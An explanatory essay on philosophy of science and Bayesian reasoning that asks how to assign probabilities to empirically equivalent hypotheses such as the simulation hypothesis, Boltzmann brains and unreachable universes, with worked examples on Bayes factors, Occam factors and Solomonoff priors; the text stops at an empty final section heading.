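# How to Assign Probability to Hypotheses That No Observation Can Separate from Their Rivals

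## Hypotheses that predict the same observations

Scientists usually choose between two hypotheses by making an observation for which the hypotheses predict different results. For some pairs, no such observation exists. Philosophers call two hypotheses empirically equivalent when both give the same probability to every observation anyone could make, and they have long argued about how strongly to believe either one. Cosmology, the study of the universe as a whole, has renewed interest in the question, and three cases come up often.

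One is the simulation hypothesis: that a computer program generates us and our surroundings. The computer would stand in base reality, the unsimulated world in which any simulation ultimately runs. If the program did its job well, people inside it would see just what people in an unsimulated world would see. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that the idea deserves serious probability, given what an advanced civilisation might be able to compute.)

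Another example concerns universes too far away for any signal to reach us. Light has had only about 14 billion years to travel since the Big Bang, so we see a limited region of space. Waiting will not always let us see more. Carroll (2017) explains in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* that space expands too quickly for a signal, even at the speed of light, to reach us from objects more than roughly ten billion light-years away. Some physicists think that conditions out there may differ from ours, including the masses of particles and the strengths of forces, and call this a multiverse.

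A Boltzmann brain, named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, is a brain that forms by chance from moving particles. Over a long enough time, random motion will produce anything, including a working brain. Carroll estimates the rate at around $e^{-10^{66}}$, a number too small for the choice of units to make a difference. These brains therefore matter only if the universe lasts far longer than $10^{10^{66}}$ years. Such a brain could hold detailed memories of a childhood that never happened. It would be surrounded by cold, almost featureless radiation and would soon fall apart.

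The Boltzmann brain and simulation hypotheses descend from René Descartes's seventeenth-century scenario in which an all-powerful demon feeds him false experiences. Philosophers call these sceptical hypotheses, in which we have the experiences we do but the world is radically different from how it seems.

### Four ways of being indistinguishable

People say "you could never tell the difference" about all three cases, and they can mean four separate things by it.

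The strictest case is full empirical equivalence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the standard example, from Newton's physics. Newton's laws predict the same observable motions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or drifting at a constant speed in some direction, so each choice of speed and direction gives another hypothesis with the same predictions. The philosopher John Earman pointed out a subtler example in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which permits universes with different overall shapes that even an idealised observer who lived for ever could not tell apart.

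Hypotheses about universes that can send us no signal also belong here, provided we count only observers who could communicate with us, since someone living in such a universe could observe it. Carroll (2018), in *Beyond Falsifiability*, grades theories by how far we can test them, and puts the general idea of a multiverse among those for which we can imagine a test but could never carry it out. Particular versions are easier to test. In one popular model, new universes form like bubbles in an expanding space. If they form often enough, some will have struck our own and left circular marks in the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the hot early universe. Cosmologists have searched for these marks and used the results to limit how often bubbles can form.

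Saying that two hypotheses agree about every observation made so far is a much weaker claim than saying they agree about every possible observation. Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, calls this weaker relation data equivalence, and it is easy to produce. Carroll compares general relativity with a version in which gravity becomes repulsive in the year 2100. Both fit every measurement to date, but observations in 2100 will distinguish them. None of the three cases fits this category neatly, though the Boltzmann brain at first appears to.

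Some hypotheses make different predictions that nobody can check in practice, because the experiment might need, for example, a particle accelerator the size of the galaxy. On the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. The branches could in principle merge again, but probably only after far longer than the age of the universe. Wolf and Read (2025), in *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology*, describe a case from cosmology. Dark energy is whatever makes the expansion of the universe speed up, and two simple models of it can agree arbitrarily closely on what astronomers measure, because the terms that govern the present era are the same in both. In one model the universe eventually collapses, while in the other the acceleration fades away. Seeing which happens would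 take something like the lifetime of the universe.

Finally, two hypotheses may differ for an outside observer and not for the person inside. This is where the simulation hypothesis falls. A technician in base reality could walk up to the computer, while the people in the program have no such view. (That assumes a flawless program. One that cut corners might leave traces, and the hypothesis would then be testable, at least in principle.)

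The Boltzmann brain hypothesis also belongs here, though less obviously. An outsider could confirm it by seeing a brain adrift in near-empty space, and it seems that we could test it from the inside by waiting. Richard Feynman argued that if the order around us were a chance fluctuation, we should expect disorder wherever we looked next, and we keep finding order. But a brain formed by chance could also have the memory of having looked and found order, so the test works only for someone who already trusts their memory.

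### Underdetermination and the appeal to auxiliary assumptions

Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination, meaning that the evidence may be insufficient to fix what we should believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces it with a simple example. Suppose we know only that someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. We can rule out six oranges, but we can't tell whether they bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples.

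One source of the problem in science is that a hypothesis predicts nothing by itself, as the French physicist Pierre Duhem stressed early in the twentieth century. It needs auxiliary assumptions about instruments, surroundings and much else, and when a prediction fails, the fault may lie with any of them. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and this time the fault lay in Newton's theory.

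The other source is rival theories that fit the same evidence. According to the strong underdetermination thesis, every theory has rivals that all possible evidence would support equally well. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, calls this "little more than speculation". The philosopher André Kukla, who defends the thesis, proposed two ways to construct a rival to any theory T. One rival is "everything T implies about observations is true, but T is false". In the other, powerful beings arrange our experience to make T look true. Kyle Stanford, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, answers that these are versions of Descartes's demon, which threaten all knowledge equally and so show nothing special about science. He is also unimpressed by the drifting Newtonian universe, because the speed of the whole universe is an idle addition to the theory that a sensible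 Newtonian can leave out. Norton suspects that when we can prove two theories equivalent, they may be one theory in two wordings. That is plausible for the drifting universe but much less so for a simulation, where the two stories differ over whether there is a computer.

The most influential reply came from Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin in 1991. Singh (2022), in *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination*, lays out its three premises. What counts as observable changes as instruments improve; theories need auxiliary assumptions to yield predictions; and those assumptions change as knowledge grows. So a verdict that two theories are equivalent holds only relative to the science of the day. The drifting universe illustrates this nicely. Nineteenth-century physicists who believed that light travels through a motionless medium, the ether, expected optical experiments to reveal absolute motion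 after all. With that assumption on board, Newton's equivalent hypotheses came apart. (The ether did not survive, and the equivalence came back.)

Critics of Laudan and Leplin reply that one can compare whole systems, each consisting of a theory and its auxiliary assumptions, and that it hardly matters if a rival stops being equivalent as long as another replaces it. Earman's examples suggest that some rivals will be replaced. But Laudan and Leplin also argued that theories with the same observable consequences can differ in support, because evidence can support a claim through a broader theory that entails it. Continental drift, for example, entails that regional climates have changed and that the magnetic alignment of old rocks differs from that of new ones. Evidence from the rocks supports drift, and through drift it supports the claim about climate, even though that claim alone implies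 nothing about magnetism.

Much of this carries over to distant regions. The claim that their signals can never reach us assumes that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, and Wolf and Read report that the DESI survey of galaxies has produced the first substantial evidence that dark energy changes over time. If dark energy faded away, some regions now out of reach could come into view, though a universe with a separate big bang would stay hidden. The simulation hypothesis depends even more on its auxiliary assumptions, because it predicts nothing in particular until someone specifies the program and what its makers want. Better instruments do not help with the Boltzmann brain hypothesis, because any new reading reaches us through the same suspect memories.

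### Bayes' theorem in odds form

To ask how much to believe a hypothesis, and how evidence should change that, most writers on these problems use Bayes' theorem. For a hypothesis H and evidence E it reads P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), where the bar means "given". Write it once for a hypothesis H₁ and once for its rival H₂, divide one by the other, and P(E) cancels:

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}\times\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

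P(H₁) is the prior probability of H₁, its probability before we take the evidence into account, and the last fraction is the prior odds. P(E | H₁) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence given H₁. The ratio of the two likelihoods is the Bayes factor. The left side is the posterior odds, the ratio of the hypotheses' probabilities after we take the evidence into account. So the posterior odds equal the Bayes factor times the prior odds.

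Suppose 1 person in 100 has a disease, and a test comes out positive for 90% of people who have it and 9% of people who do not. The prior odds of disease are 1 to 99. A positive result has a Bayes factor of 0.90 / 0.09 = 10, so the posterior odds are 10 to 99, a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. Counting people gives the same answer, since among 10,000 people, 90 of the 100 sick and 891 of the 9,900 healthy test positive, and 90/981 is about 9%. A second positive result, if its errors are independent of the first, multiplies the odds by ten again, to 100 to 99, or just over 50%.

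If the odds that a patient is sick are 1 to 99, a test that comes out positive equally often for the sick and the healthy has a Bayes factor of 1 and leaves the odds at 1 to 99. In the same way, every possible observation has a Bayes factor of 1 for two empirically equivalent hypotheses, so no observation can change their relative odds.

### Refusing the question, ignoring it, and suspending belief

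One response is that there is nothing here to assign a probability to. The logical positivists tied the meaning of a statement to the observations that would verify it. On that criterion, a person who says the universe is at rest and a person who says it is drifting do not disagree. Some idealists, who hold that minds or experiences are fundamental, have similarly argued that an external physical world is redundant or meaningless. McQueen and Müller (2026), one a realist and the other an idealist, continue that dispute in *Realism about the external world* and treat it as one that experiment cannot easily resolve.

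Karl Popper wanted theories to be falsifiable, that is, to rule out some conceivable observation. Popper (1957) wrote that his question was "When should a theory be ranked as scientific?" and not when a theory is true. In *Defend the integrity of physics* (2014), the cosmologists George Ellis and Joseph Silk applied his demand to string theory and the multiverse. They object to exempting speculative theories from experimental test, and they want a theory's supporters to name the evidence that would make them give it up. But Ellis does not infer that there are no other universes. In *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* he calls the multiverse a philosophical proposal and accepts that good plausibility arguments may support it.

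Carroll answers that Popper's targets, such as Freud's psychoanalysis, could accommodate any facts, whereas the multiverse is a definite claim about what exists and might be true. He seems to be right about this. Whether a hypothesis is "unscientific" may be a fair guide to whether physicists should spend time on it, but it does not determine how probable the hypothesis is.

Others have the opposite reaction, granting that such hypotheses are meaningful but seeing no reason to worry about them. They hold that the mere possibility of a rival should not lower our confidence. Philip Kitcher's challenge to defenders of underdetermination was "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious". Carroll similarly argues that we should trust our senses unless we have a strong reason to suspect that a demon is deceiving us. That is sound advice, but in the case of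 Boltzmann brains, physics itself may supply a reason for doubt. Some well-supported models of the universe arguably predict these brains in vast numbers, and some philosophers hold that the number of observers in a hypothesis bears on its probability.

Van Fraassen, who made the drifting universe famous in *The Scientific Image* (1980), takes a position between these. His constructive empiricism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* presents it, holds that science aims at empirically adequate theories, which are roughly those whose claims about observable things are true. Accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to work with it. A "scientific agnostic" accepts a theory but neither believes nor disbelieves its claims about unobservable things. Unlike the positivists, van Fraassen reads theories literally, so he takes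 those claims to be true or false. In his view, a "scientific gnostic" who believes the whole theory goes further than science requires, but need not be irrational.

Underdetermination is a poor basis for this agnosticism because it would also forbid the belief that van Fraassen recommends. Gideon Rosen observed that our evidence fits "this theory is right about all observable phenomena" and "this theory is right about everything observed so far" equally well. Van Fraassen himself argues more modestly that belief in empirical adequacy risks less than belief in truth and is enough to make sense of what scientists do. He counts a distant object as observable if we would see it were we close by. By that standard a planet in an unreachable universe seems to be observable, so his agnosticism about unobservable things would not cover it.

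Van Fraassen disagrees with Carroll about simplicity. Carroll gives the theory that gravity will reverse in 2100 almost no prior probability, because it adds a complication and gains nothing. Van Fraassen thinks it absurd, without some special metaphysical or theological view, to suppose that the world is more likely to be simple than complicated. He considers simplicity a reason to work with a theory, but not to think it true.

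## What Bayes' theorem says when the evidence cannot discriminate

When the Bayes factor is 1, the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Someone who thinks ordinary gravity is a million times as probable as Carroll's theory that gravity will reverse in 2100 will still think so after any measurement before that year, and someone who began at even odds will still be at even odds. This result does not constrain the prior odds themselves.

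Having no evidence either way about a hypothesis does not make it 50% probable, though people often infer that it does. If you roll a die under a cup, you have no evidence about how it landed, yet few people would bet at even odds that it shows a six. The inference also leads to contradiction when there are more than two hypotheses. Suppose our experience is equally likely whether we live in an ordinary world, in a simulation or under the influence of Descartes's demon. If a lack of evidence made each hypothesis 50% probable, the three probabilities would add up to 150%. Assigning a third to each avoids the contradiction, but that is a choice of prior probabilities and needs its own justification.

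In *1% Skepticism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel assigns a combined probability of about 1% to all radically sceptical scenarios, including that he is a brain in a vat, that he is dreaming, and that he came into existence moments ago. The figure is debatable, but it is consistent with the claim that no experience could distinguish these scenarios from ordinary life.

Evidence that cannot separate two hypotheses may make both more probable by making a third less probable. Suppose we give 60% to an ordinary world, 15% to a simulation and 25% to a hypothesis under which experience would usually be chaotic. We then observe order, which has probability 0.8 under each of the first two and 0.2 under the third. The probabilities become about 74%, 18% and 8%. The simulation is now more probable than it was, but the ordinary world is still four times as probable as the simulation.

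### Flexible hypotheses and the marginal likelihood

Two hypotheses that can both accommodate the evidence need not give it the same likelihood. Many hypotheses have a free parameter, a quantity whose value they leave open. To find the likelihood of such a hypothesis, we average over the possible values θ, weighting each by its prior probability density π(θ):

$$P(E\mid H)=\int P(E\mid\theta,H)\,\pi(\theta\mid H)\,d\theta$$

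Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood. Schwartz (2026), in *BootLoops*, illustrates it with a coin. If the coin is fair, any particular sequence of n tosses has probability 2⁻ⁿ. If its chance of heads is some unknown x, and every x from 0 to 1 is equally probable beforehand, then a particular sequence containing k heads has probability

$$\int_0^1 x^k(1-x)^{n-k}\,dx=\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}}$$

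where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of different orders in which n tosses can produce k heads. Suppose that 20 tosses produce 10 heads. There is a way to find the value of the integral without calculus. Pick 21 random numbers between 0 and 1, let the first be the coin's chance of heads, and count each of the other 20 as a head if it is smaller than the first. The first number is equally likely to take any place when we rank all 21, so every total from 0 heads to 20 heads has probability 1/21. Ten heads can come in 184,756 different orders, all equally probable, so each order has probability 1/(21 × 184,756), or 1 in 3,879,876. For the fair coin the figure is 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. Dividing one by the other gives a Bayes factor of about 3.7 in favour of the fair coin. Even prior odds would become a probability of 79% that the coin is fair.

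The flexible hypothesis allows x = ½, which fits the tosses exactly as well as the fair coin does, but it also spreads probability over values such as 0.9, on which ten heads in twenty would be very surprising. The review *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020) separates the two effects by writing the marginal likelihood as the likelihood at the best-fitting value times an "Occam factor" between 0 and 1. In our example the factor is 1/3.7, or 0.27. The name comes from Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. The physicist David MacKay made the connection well known, and his *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (2003) shows that Bayesian comparison penalises needless flexibility even when the simpler hypothesis has no higher prior.

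Sometimes the data favour the more flexible hypothesis. For 8 heads in 10 tosses, Schwartz finds a Bayes factor of about 2.1 in favour of the coin of unknown bias over the fair coin. The factor would have been 6.9 for the single best value, x = 0.8, so averaging over the possible biases removes most of the gain.

The size of the penalty depends on how widely the prior spreads. If the rival to the fair coin limits the probability of heads to between 0.4 and 0.6, ten heads in twenty tosses favour the fair coin by only 1.1 to 1. We have some idea which values are reasonable for a coin. But the free parameters in a simulation hypothesis include what the simulators want and how much computing power they have, and we have no sample of simulators from which to estimate these.

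Two hypotheses sometimes tie exactly on a set of data. Schwartz describes biologists who use DNA to compare possible family trees for a few species. If swapping the species' labels turns one tree into another and leaves the relevant counts in the DNA unchanged, the two trees have equal marginal likelihoods. But a longer stretch of DNA could break the tie, and two hypotheses are empirically equivalent only if they tie on all possible data.

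### Tailoring a hypothesis to the data

Suppose a person's whole experience could be written as a string of n bits. The hypothesis "my experiences are random bits" is compatible with every possible string, but it gives each one a probability of only 2⁻ⁿ, which is extremely small for any real experience.

In *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories* (2016), the philosopher Michael Huemer gives a sense of what such an experience would be like. He programmed a computer to colour each dot in a 1,000 by 1,000 grid at random from 16.7 million colours. Each dot's colour takes 24 bits to specify, so the probability of any given picture is about 2 to the power of minus 24 million. Huemer generated 200 pictures, and every one looked like static.

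A defender of the random-bits hypothesis could amend it to "my experiences are random bits, and the bits are exactly these", followed by the string. This raises the likelihood from 2⁻ⁿ to 1. But there are 2ⁿ such amended hypotheses, one for each string, and they must share the prior probability of the original. Each gets 2⁻ⁿ of it, so the amendment raises the likelihood by a factor of 2ⁿ and lowers the prior by the same factor.

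The same exchange happens with any hypothesis H and any added assumption A. Multiply the prior of the combined hypothesis, "H and A", by its likelihood:

$$P(H\wedge A)\,P(E\mid H\wedge A)=P(H\wedge A\wedge E)\le P(H\wedge E)=P(H)\,P(E\mid H)$$

The symbol ∧ means "and". The inequality holds because three things cannot be true together more often than two of them are. Posterior probabilities are proportional to prior times likelihood, so "H and A" can never be more probable than H alone. The two are equally probable when H and the evidence together make A certain, as they did with the bits. It also follows that if adding A to H makes the evidence a thousand times as likely, the prior probability of A given H was at most one in a thousand. Huemer sums this up in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value* as "no free lunch".

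The usual mistake is to write data already seen into a hypothesis and then give the new hypothesis the prior that the old one deserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* makes the related point that it is easy to invent hypotheses that entail all the evidence we have, and that only their priors can count against them because their likelihoods are 1.

Huemer uses the argument against the hypothesis that he is a brain in a vat, kept alive by scientists whose computer feeds it experiences. The broad form of this hypothesis leaves open what the experiences are like, while a narrow form adds that they are orderly, like a normal person's. Suppose, for illustration, that the broad hypothesis and the ordinary-world hypothesis have equal priors, and that orderly experience has probability 1/2 in an ordinary world and 1/1,000 for a brain in a vat.

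| What both hypotheses state | Prior odds, ordinary world to vat | Bayes factor | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about order | 1 to 1 | 500 | 500 to 1 |
| That experience is orderly | 500 to 1 | 1 | 500 to 1 |

The hypotheses predict orderly experience equally well only in the second row, where the prior odds already include the perfect-simulation hypothesis's whole disadvantage. The hypothesis that we live in a simulation that looks exactly like an ordinary world is narrow, so it would be a mistake to give it the prior that belongs to "we are in a simulation of some kind".

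Huemer considers the reply that the ordinary-world hypothesis has the same problem, since a creature with reliable senses might have been an octopus or lived on Mars. He agrees that neither broad hypothesis makes our exact experiences likely, so he compares them only on general features, such as our seeming to see lasting objects. He also accepts the objection that a real world might be chaotic, and therefore adds lasting objects and laws of nature to the ordinary-world hypothesis. He argues that the vat hypothesis needs them just as much, because vats and computers are lasting objects, and that even with them it does not ensure that the brain's experiences will be orderly.

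This seems right, but its strength depends on the figure of 1/1,000. Huemer offers no estimate of his own. He argues that orderly experience would be a tiny fraction of what a computer could produce, and that few of the purposes scientists might have would lead them to simulate a humdrum life. Someone who expected simulators to favour orderly worlds might put the figure at 1/4, which would reduce the ordinary world's advantage to 2 to 1.

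Tailoring is sometimes justified. When nineteenth-century astronomers added an eighth planet to Newton's theory to account for the path of Uranus, they lowered the theory's prior in this way. But the amended theory also implied that astronomers would find a planet in a particular part of the sky, which was very unlikely otherwise, and the sighting of Neptune more than made up for the loss. If a hypothesis is built to match its rival in every possible observation, no observation can make up for its lower prior.

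The argument does not apply to some hypotheses. Huemer's example is Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves round the Sun, which contradicted what people thought they saw but could not have explained just any motion in the sky. Rival interpretations of quantum mechanics are similar. Each makes the predictions of a precise theory, and nobody had to add the results of particular experiments to make it fit. An argument for preferring one interpretation has to rest on something else, such as its simplicity.

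### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

To calculate the probability of a hypothesis, we have to divide by P(E), the overall probability of the evidence. P(E) is a sum over every possible hypothesis, including those nobody has thought of, which philosophers group into a "catch-all" hypothesis that none of the listed ones is true. Nobody knows how likely the evidence is if the catch-all is true, so nobody can calculate P(E). We don't need P(E) to calculate the odds of one hypothesis against another, because it cancels.

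In a discussion that *G.A. Barnard* (2014) reproduces, the British statisticians George Barnard and Dennis Lindley disagreed about how to allow for hypotheses not on the list. Lindley, a Bayesian, was content to set aside a small probability ε for them and treat the other probabilities as conditional on the remaining 1 − ε. Barnard answered that ε could be anything up to 1, so we would not know what the listed probabilities add up to and could not compare posteriors from different experiments.

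Barnard was right about absolute probabilities, but Lindley's conditional ones still give the odds between the known hypotheses and an upper limit on the probability of each. Suppose the odds of an ordinary world to a simulation are 4 to 1. If those are the only possibilities, their probabilities are 80% and 20%. If unimagined hypotheses should get half the total probability, the figures fall to 40% and 10%, and if they should get nine-tenths, to 8% and 2%. The odds are 4 to 1 in all three cases, and both probabilities are highest when there are no other hypotheses.

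As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this makes low probabilities more secure than high ones. If a hypothesis is 1,000 times less probable than its rival, its probability is below 0.1%, however many possibilities we have overlooked. But we cannot conclude that the rival's probability is above 99.9%, because something we have not thought of may be better than both. An argument of this sort might therefore show that we are almost certainly not in a particular kind of simulation, without showing that the world is as physics describes it.

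### Why more data cannot help

Bayesians usually answer the objection that prior probabilities are subjective by saying that priors "wash out", meaning that people who start with different priors come to agree as evidence accumulates. This is a good answer for many scientific questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a fair coin with one whose chance of heads is 3/4. If 100 tosses give 72 heads, the Bayes factor is about 17,800 in favour of the weighted coin, so someone who started out 100 to 1 in favour of the fair coin ends up about 178 to 1 in favour of the weighted one.

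A theorem guarantees that this will very probably happen, under certain conditions. The chief one is that the hypotheses must differ in the probabilities they give to observable outcomes. The proof uses a measure of how much an observation can be expected to tell us if H₁ is true, summed over the possible outcomes o:

$$\sum_o P(o\mid H_1)\,\log_2\frac{P(o\mid H_1)}{P(o\mid H_2)}$$

The sum is never negative, and it is zero only if the two hypotheses give every outcome the same probability. If the weighted coin is the one being tossed, each toss provides about 0.19 bits of evidence on average. Odds of 100 to 1 amount to log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, so it takes around 35 tosses to overcome them.

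Empirically equivalent hypotheses assign the same probability to every possible observation, so each observation provides zero bits of evidence between them, and prior odds of 100 to 1 (6.6 bits) stay the same. If one person starts at 100 to 1 for a simulation and another at 100 to 1 against, their odds will still differ by a factor of 10,000 after any number of experiments.

The two might still come closer to agreement by arguing, since people can revise their priors when they notice a new consideration or find a flaw in an old one. The encyclopedia's example is the long debate over how to interpret quantum mechanics. Much of that debate relies on thought experiments, which supply no new data but can show that a view is less plausible than it first appeared.

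## Where prior probabilities come from, and the case of quantum mechanics

Evidence cannot change the odds between empirically equivalent hypotheses, so those odds depend entirely on the hypotheses' prior probabilities. Many Bayesians think rationality places few limits on these. On this view, people must keep their probabilities consistent with one another and update them by Bayes' theorem, but they may otherwise choose any priors they like. Philosophers who find this too permissive have looked for rules that would narrow the choice.

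### Simplicity and the length of programs

The most popular rule is to give simpler hypotheses higher priors, which requires some way of measuring simplicity. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed measuring it by the length of a computer program. Imagine writing a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, then running it on a universal computer, which is one that can imitate any other. Solomonoff's prior for a string of data b is the chance that the output begins with b:

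$$\lambda_U(b)=\sum_{p}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here U is the computer, ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, and the sum runs over the programs that make U print b, excluding those that only add extra bits to a working program. A particular 10-bit program comes up once in 1,024 attempts and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million, so short programs contribute most. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a guide to the field, presents the method as a compromise between Occam's razor and Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts.

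Suppose we have seen ten zeros and want to predict the next digit. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) compares two short Python programs. One prints zeros forever and takes two lines. The other prints ten zeros and then ones forever, and needs extra lines to count to ten. If the extra lines came to 20 bits, the first program would be about a million times as probable, and we should expect another zero.

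The same weighting applies to programs that never differ in their output. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), the probability that a particular program p produced the string x is 2 to the power of minus its length, divided by the total weight of all the programs that produce x. For two programs with the same output the total cancels, and the odds depend only on the difference in length. Suppose that one program computes a world directly, while another computes a larger world containing a computer that runs the first, and that this takes 30 more bits. The odds are then 2³⁰, or about a billion to one, against the simulation. (Some short programs might also produce worlds whose inhabitants run simulations of their own.)

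The figure depends on the programming language. Neth describes a "gruesome" universal computer on which "ten zeros, then ones" has a shorter program than "all zeros". The name comes from Nelson Goodman, the philosopher who called an emerald "grue" if it is green and has already been observed, or blue and has not. Solomonoff's defenders answer that any universal computer can run another's programs through an interpreter of fixed length, so the lengths of a string's shortest programs on the two computers can't differ by more than that. But if the interpreter takes 100 bits in each direction, a 30-bit difference between two strings' shortest programs on one computer can disappear or reverse on the other. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, adds that for any given string, we can choose two computers on which its shortest programs differ in length by any amount.

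Defenders also point out that Solomonoff priors based on different computers come to agree in their predictions as data accumulate. But this washing out of priors can't help when two programs always give the same output. Neth argues that even in ordinary cases, convergence requires giving up computability, because no computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly and its computable approximations do not always converge.

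Sterkenburg explains the limit on computers with an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any program that predicts digits, a second program can calculate the first one's probabilities for the next digit at each step, and write down a digit to which the first gave a probability of no more than one half. The first program never learns to predict the resulting sequence, so no program can eventually learn to predict every pattern that a program can generate.

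Sterkenburg's other doubt matters more for equivalent hypotheses. Solomonoff's method succeeds at prediction because it gives some weight to every hypothesis in a very large class, and it would still succeed if the weights had nothing to do with program length. Schemes that give length no special role can even produce the same probabilities for data. If that is right, the method's success at prediction is no reason to think that the shorter of two programs with the same output is more likely to be the true one.

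One way to avoid the problem of language is to accept only conclusions that hold on every universal computer. McQueen and Müller present an idealist theory that does this. It treats a person at a given moment as a pattern of data and uses Solomonoff's method to assign probabilities to the next pattern. The odds between two programs with the same output would fail the test, since they change from one computer to another. The theory does not need these odds, because on this theory the pattern is not located in any underlying world. At the basic level there is then no fact about whether a simulation produces the pattern, so the theory avoids the problem of language by giving up the original question.

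### Explanatory virtues

People often believe a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than any other they can think of. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. When rivals fit the evidence equally well, supporters of this method compare them on other virtues. *The sky is blue, and other reasons quantum mechanics is not underdetermined* (Wallace, 2022) lists simplicity, elegance, parsimony, agreement with the everyday picture of the world, locality (the absence of instant action at a distance) and usefulness in solving other philosophical problems. A Bayesian can give hypotheses with these virtues higher prior probabilities.

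An unsimulated world does better than a simulated one by most of these standards. Both explain why a table seems to be in front of us, but the simulation also needs a computer, somewhere to keep it and a reason for running it. It is harder to say how much lower the simulation's probability should be. Nobody knows how to weigh elegance against parsimony, and these virtues may not indicate truth at all. Simple theories may often have turned out well, but scientists learned this by checking predictions, so we cannot infer from that record whether simplicity is a guide to truth where there is nothing to check.

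The best available explanation may be a poor one. Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, follow the philosopher Peter Lipton in holding that inference to the best explanation is legitimate only if at least one candidate is reasonably satisfactory. If the three explanations we have thought of deserve probabilities of 5%, 3% and 1%, the best of them is 95% likely to be false.

### Indifference and the box factory

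Under the indifference principle, we divide probability equally among possibilities that we have no reason to rank. This works well for a die but can produce contradictions for quantities that vary continuously, as in an example that van Fraassen made famous.

A factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot long, and we know nothing else about it. How probable is it that the next cube has a side shorter than half a foot? If we spread our probability evenly over the lengths, the answer is 1/2. But we could equally describe the factory as making cubes whose faces have an area between 0 and 1 square foot. A half-foot side gives a face of 1/4 of a square foot, so an even spread over areas gives 1/4. The volume lies between 0 and 1 cubic foot, and a half-foot side gives a volume of 1/8 of a cubic foot, so an even spread over volumes gives 1/8. Each answer follows from treating the possibilities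 alike, and we have no reason to prefer one description to another.

We could settle the matter by finding out how the factory works. If a machine sets the length by spinning an evenly weighted dial, the answer is 1/2. Adlam and Barandes argue more generally that indifference is justified only when it reflects features of the process that selects the outcome. They point out that if 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, 43% is only the fraction that are red until someone picks a marble, and it becomes the probability of picking red only if the picking ignores colour. Similarly, we can't infer where a dart will land from the symmetry of the dartboard unless people throw evenly around the centre.

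This seems to be the right diagnosis of the factory, and it makes the principle nearly useless for hypotheses about the whole world. We know of no process that chose between a simulated world and an unsimulated one. (Some philosophers defend a narrower principle, which applies only to the question of which observer one is.)

### Low priors for sceptical hypotheses

Some philosophers think that rationality requires a low prior for any hypothesis on which our ordinary methods of finding things out would fail. Schwarz makes this case in *Are we living in a computer simulation?* He considers worlds that match ours up to today, and so fit all our evidence, but in which everything turns into plum jam tomorrow. There are at least as many of these worlds as ones that carry on normally, yet we expect tomorrow to be normal. A Bayesian can make sense of this expectation only by giving the plum-jam worlds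 far lower priors.

Schwarz says the same of hallucinations. He could be Napoleon, directing troops on a battlefield while hallucinating exactly his present experience of typing in a café. He can't rule this out by looking around, but he would be foolish to take it seriously. If a simulated person's experiences are deceptive in the same way, the simulation hypothesis should have a similarly low prior.

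The philosopher David Chalmers denies that they would be deceptive. He thinks a simulated tree is still a tree, because being a tree only requires having the right causal relations to other things and to our experiences. Schwarz isn't persuaded, and argues that even if Chalmers is right, the hypothesis still adds an outer layer of reality that we can't access. He compares it to the idea that the café is full of angels who never interact with ordinary matter.

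An obvious objection is that this begs the question against someone who believes we are in a simulation. Schwarz agrees, and answers, "We shouldn't try to engage with a skeptic on their own ground." He has a point. Anyone who expects bread to be nourishing tomorrow has already given low priors to many hypotheses that fit the evidence, and could not justify doing so to someone who refused to do the same.

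In her doctoral thesis, *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, de Canson (2020) asks whether we are justified in being confident that bread will go on nourishing us and that planes will go on flying. Many Bayesians judge probabilities by how well things turn out for people who hold them. De Canson instead asks whether a person's means of inquiry support the belief, and concludes that by this standard no consistent set of probabilities about unobserved things is more justified than another. It follows that a person who is 99% confident of being in a simulation is no less justified than a person who is 1% confident, but also that we are not justified in expecting bread to nourish us. Most people will take the second result as a reason to reject her standard.

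Schwarz's argument is strongest for simulations that would make most of our beliefs false, and weaker for the kind that Chalmers describes. Learning anything requires us to expect the future to resemble the past, but it does not require us to deny that there is an outer layer of reality. A person could do physics while undecided about whether one exists. Schwarz relies on parsimony at this point, so the doubts about parsimony apply. His argument also does not settle how low the prior should be. He calls it "negligible", whereas Schwitzgebel gives all radically sceptical scenarios together a probability of 1%, which most people would take seriously as the risk of a house fire.

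### Ranges of probability, or none at all

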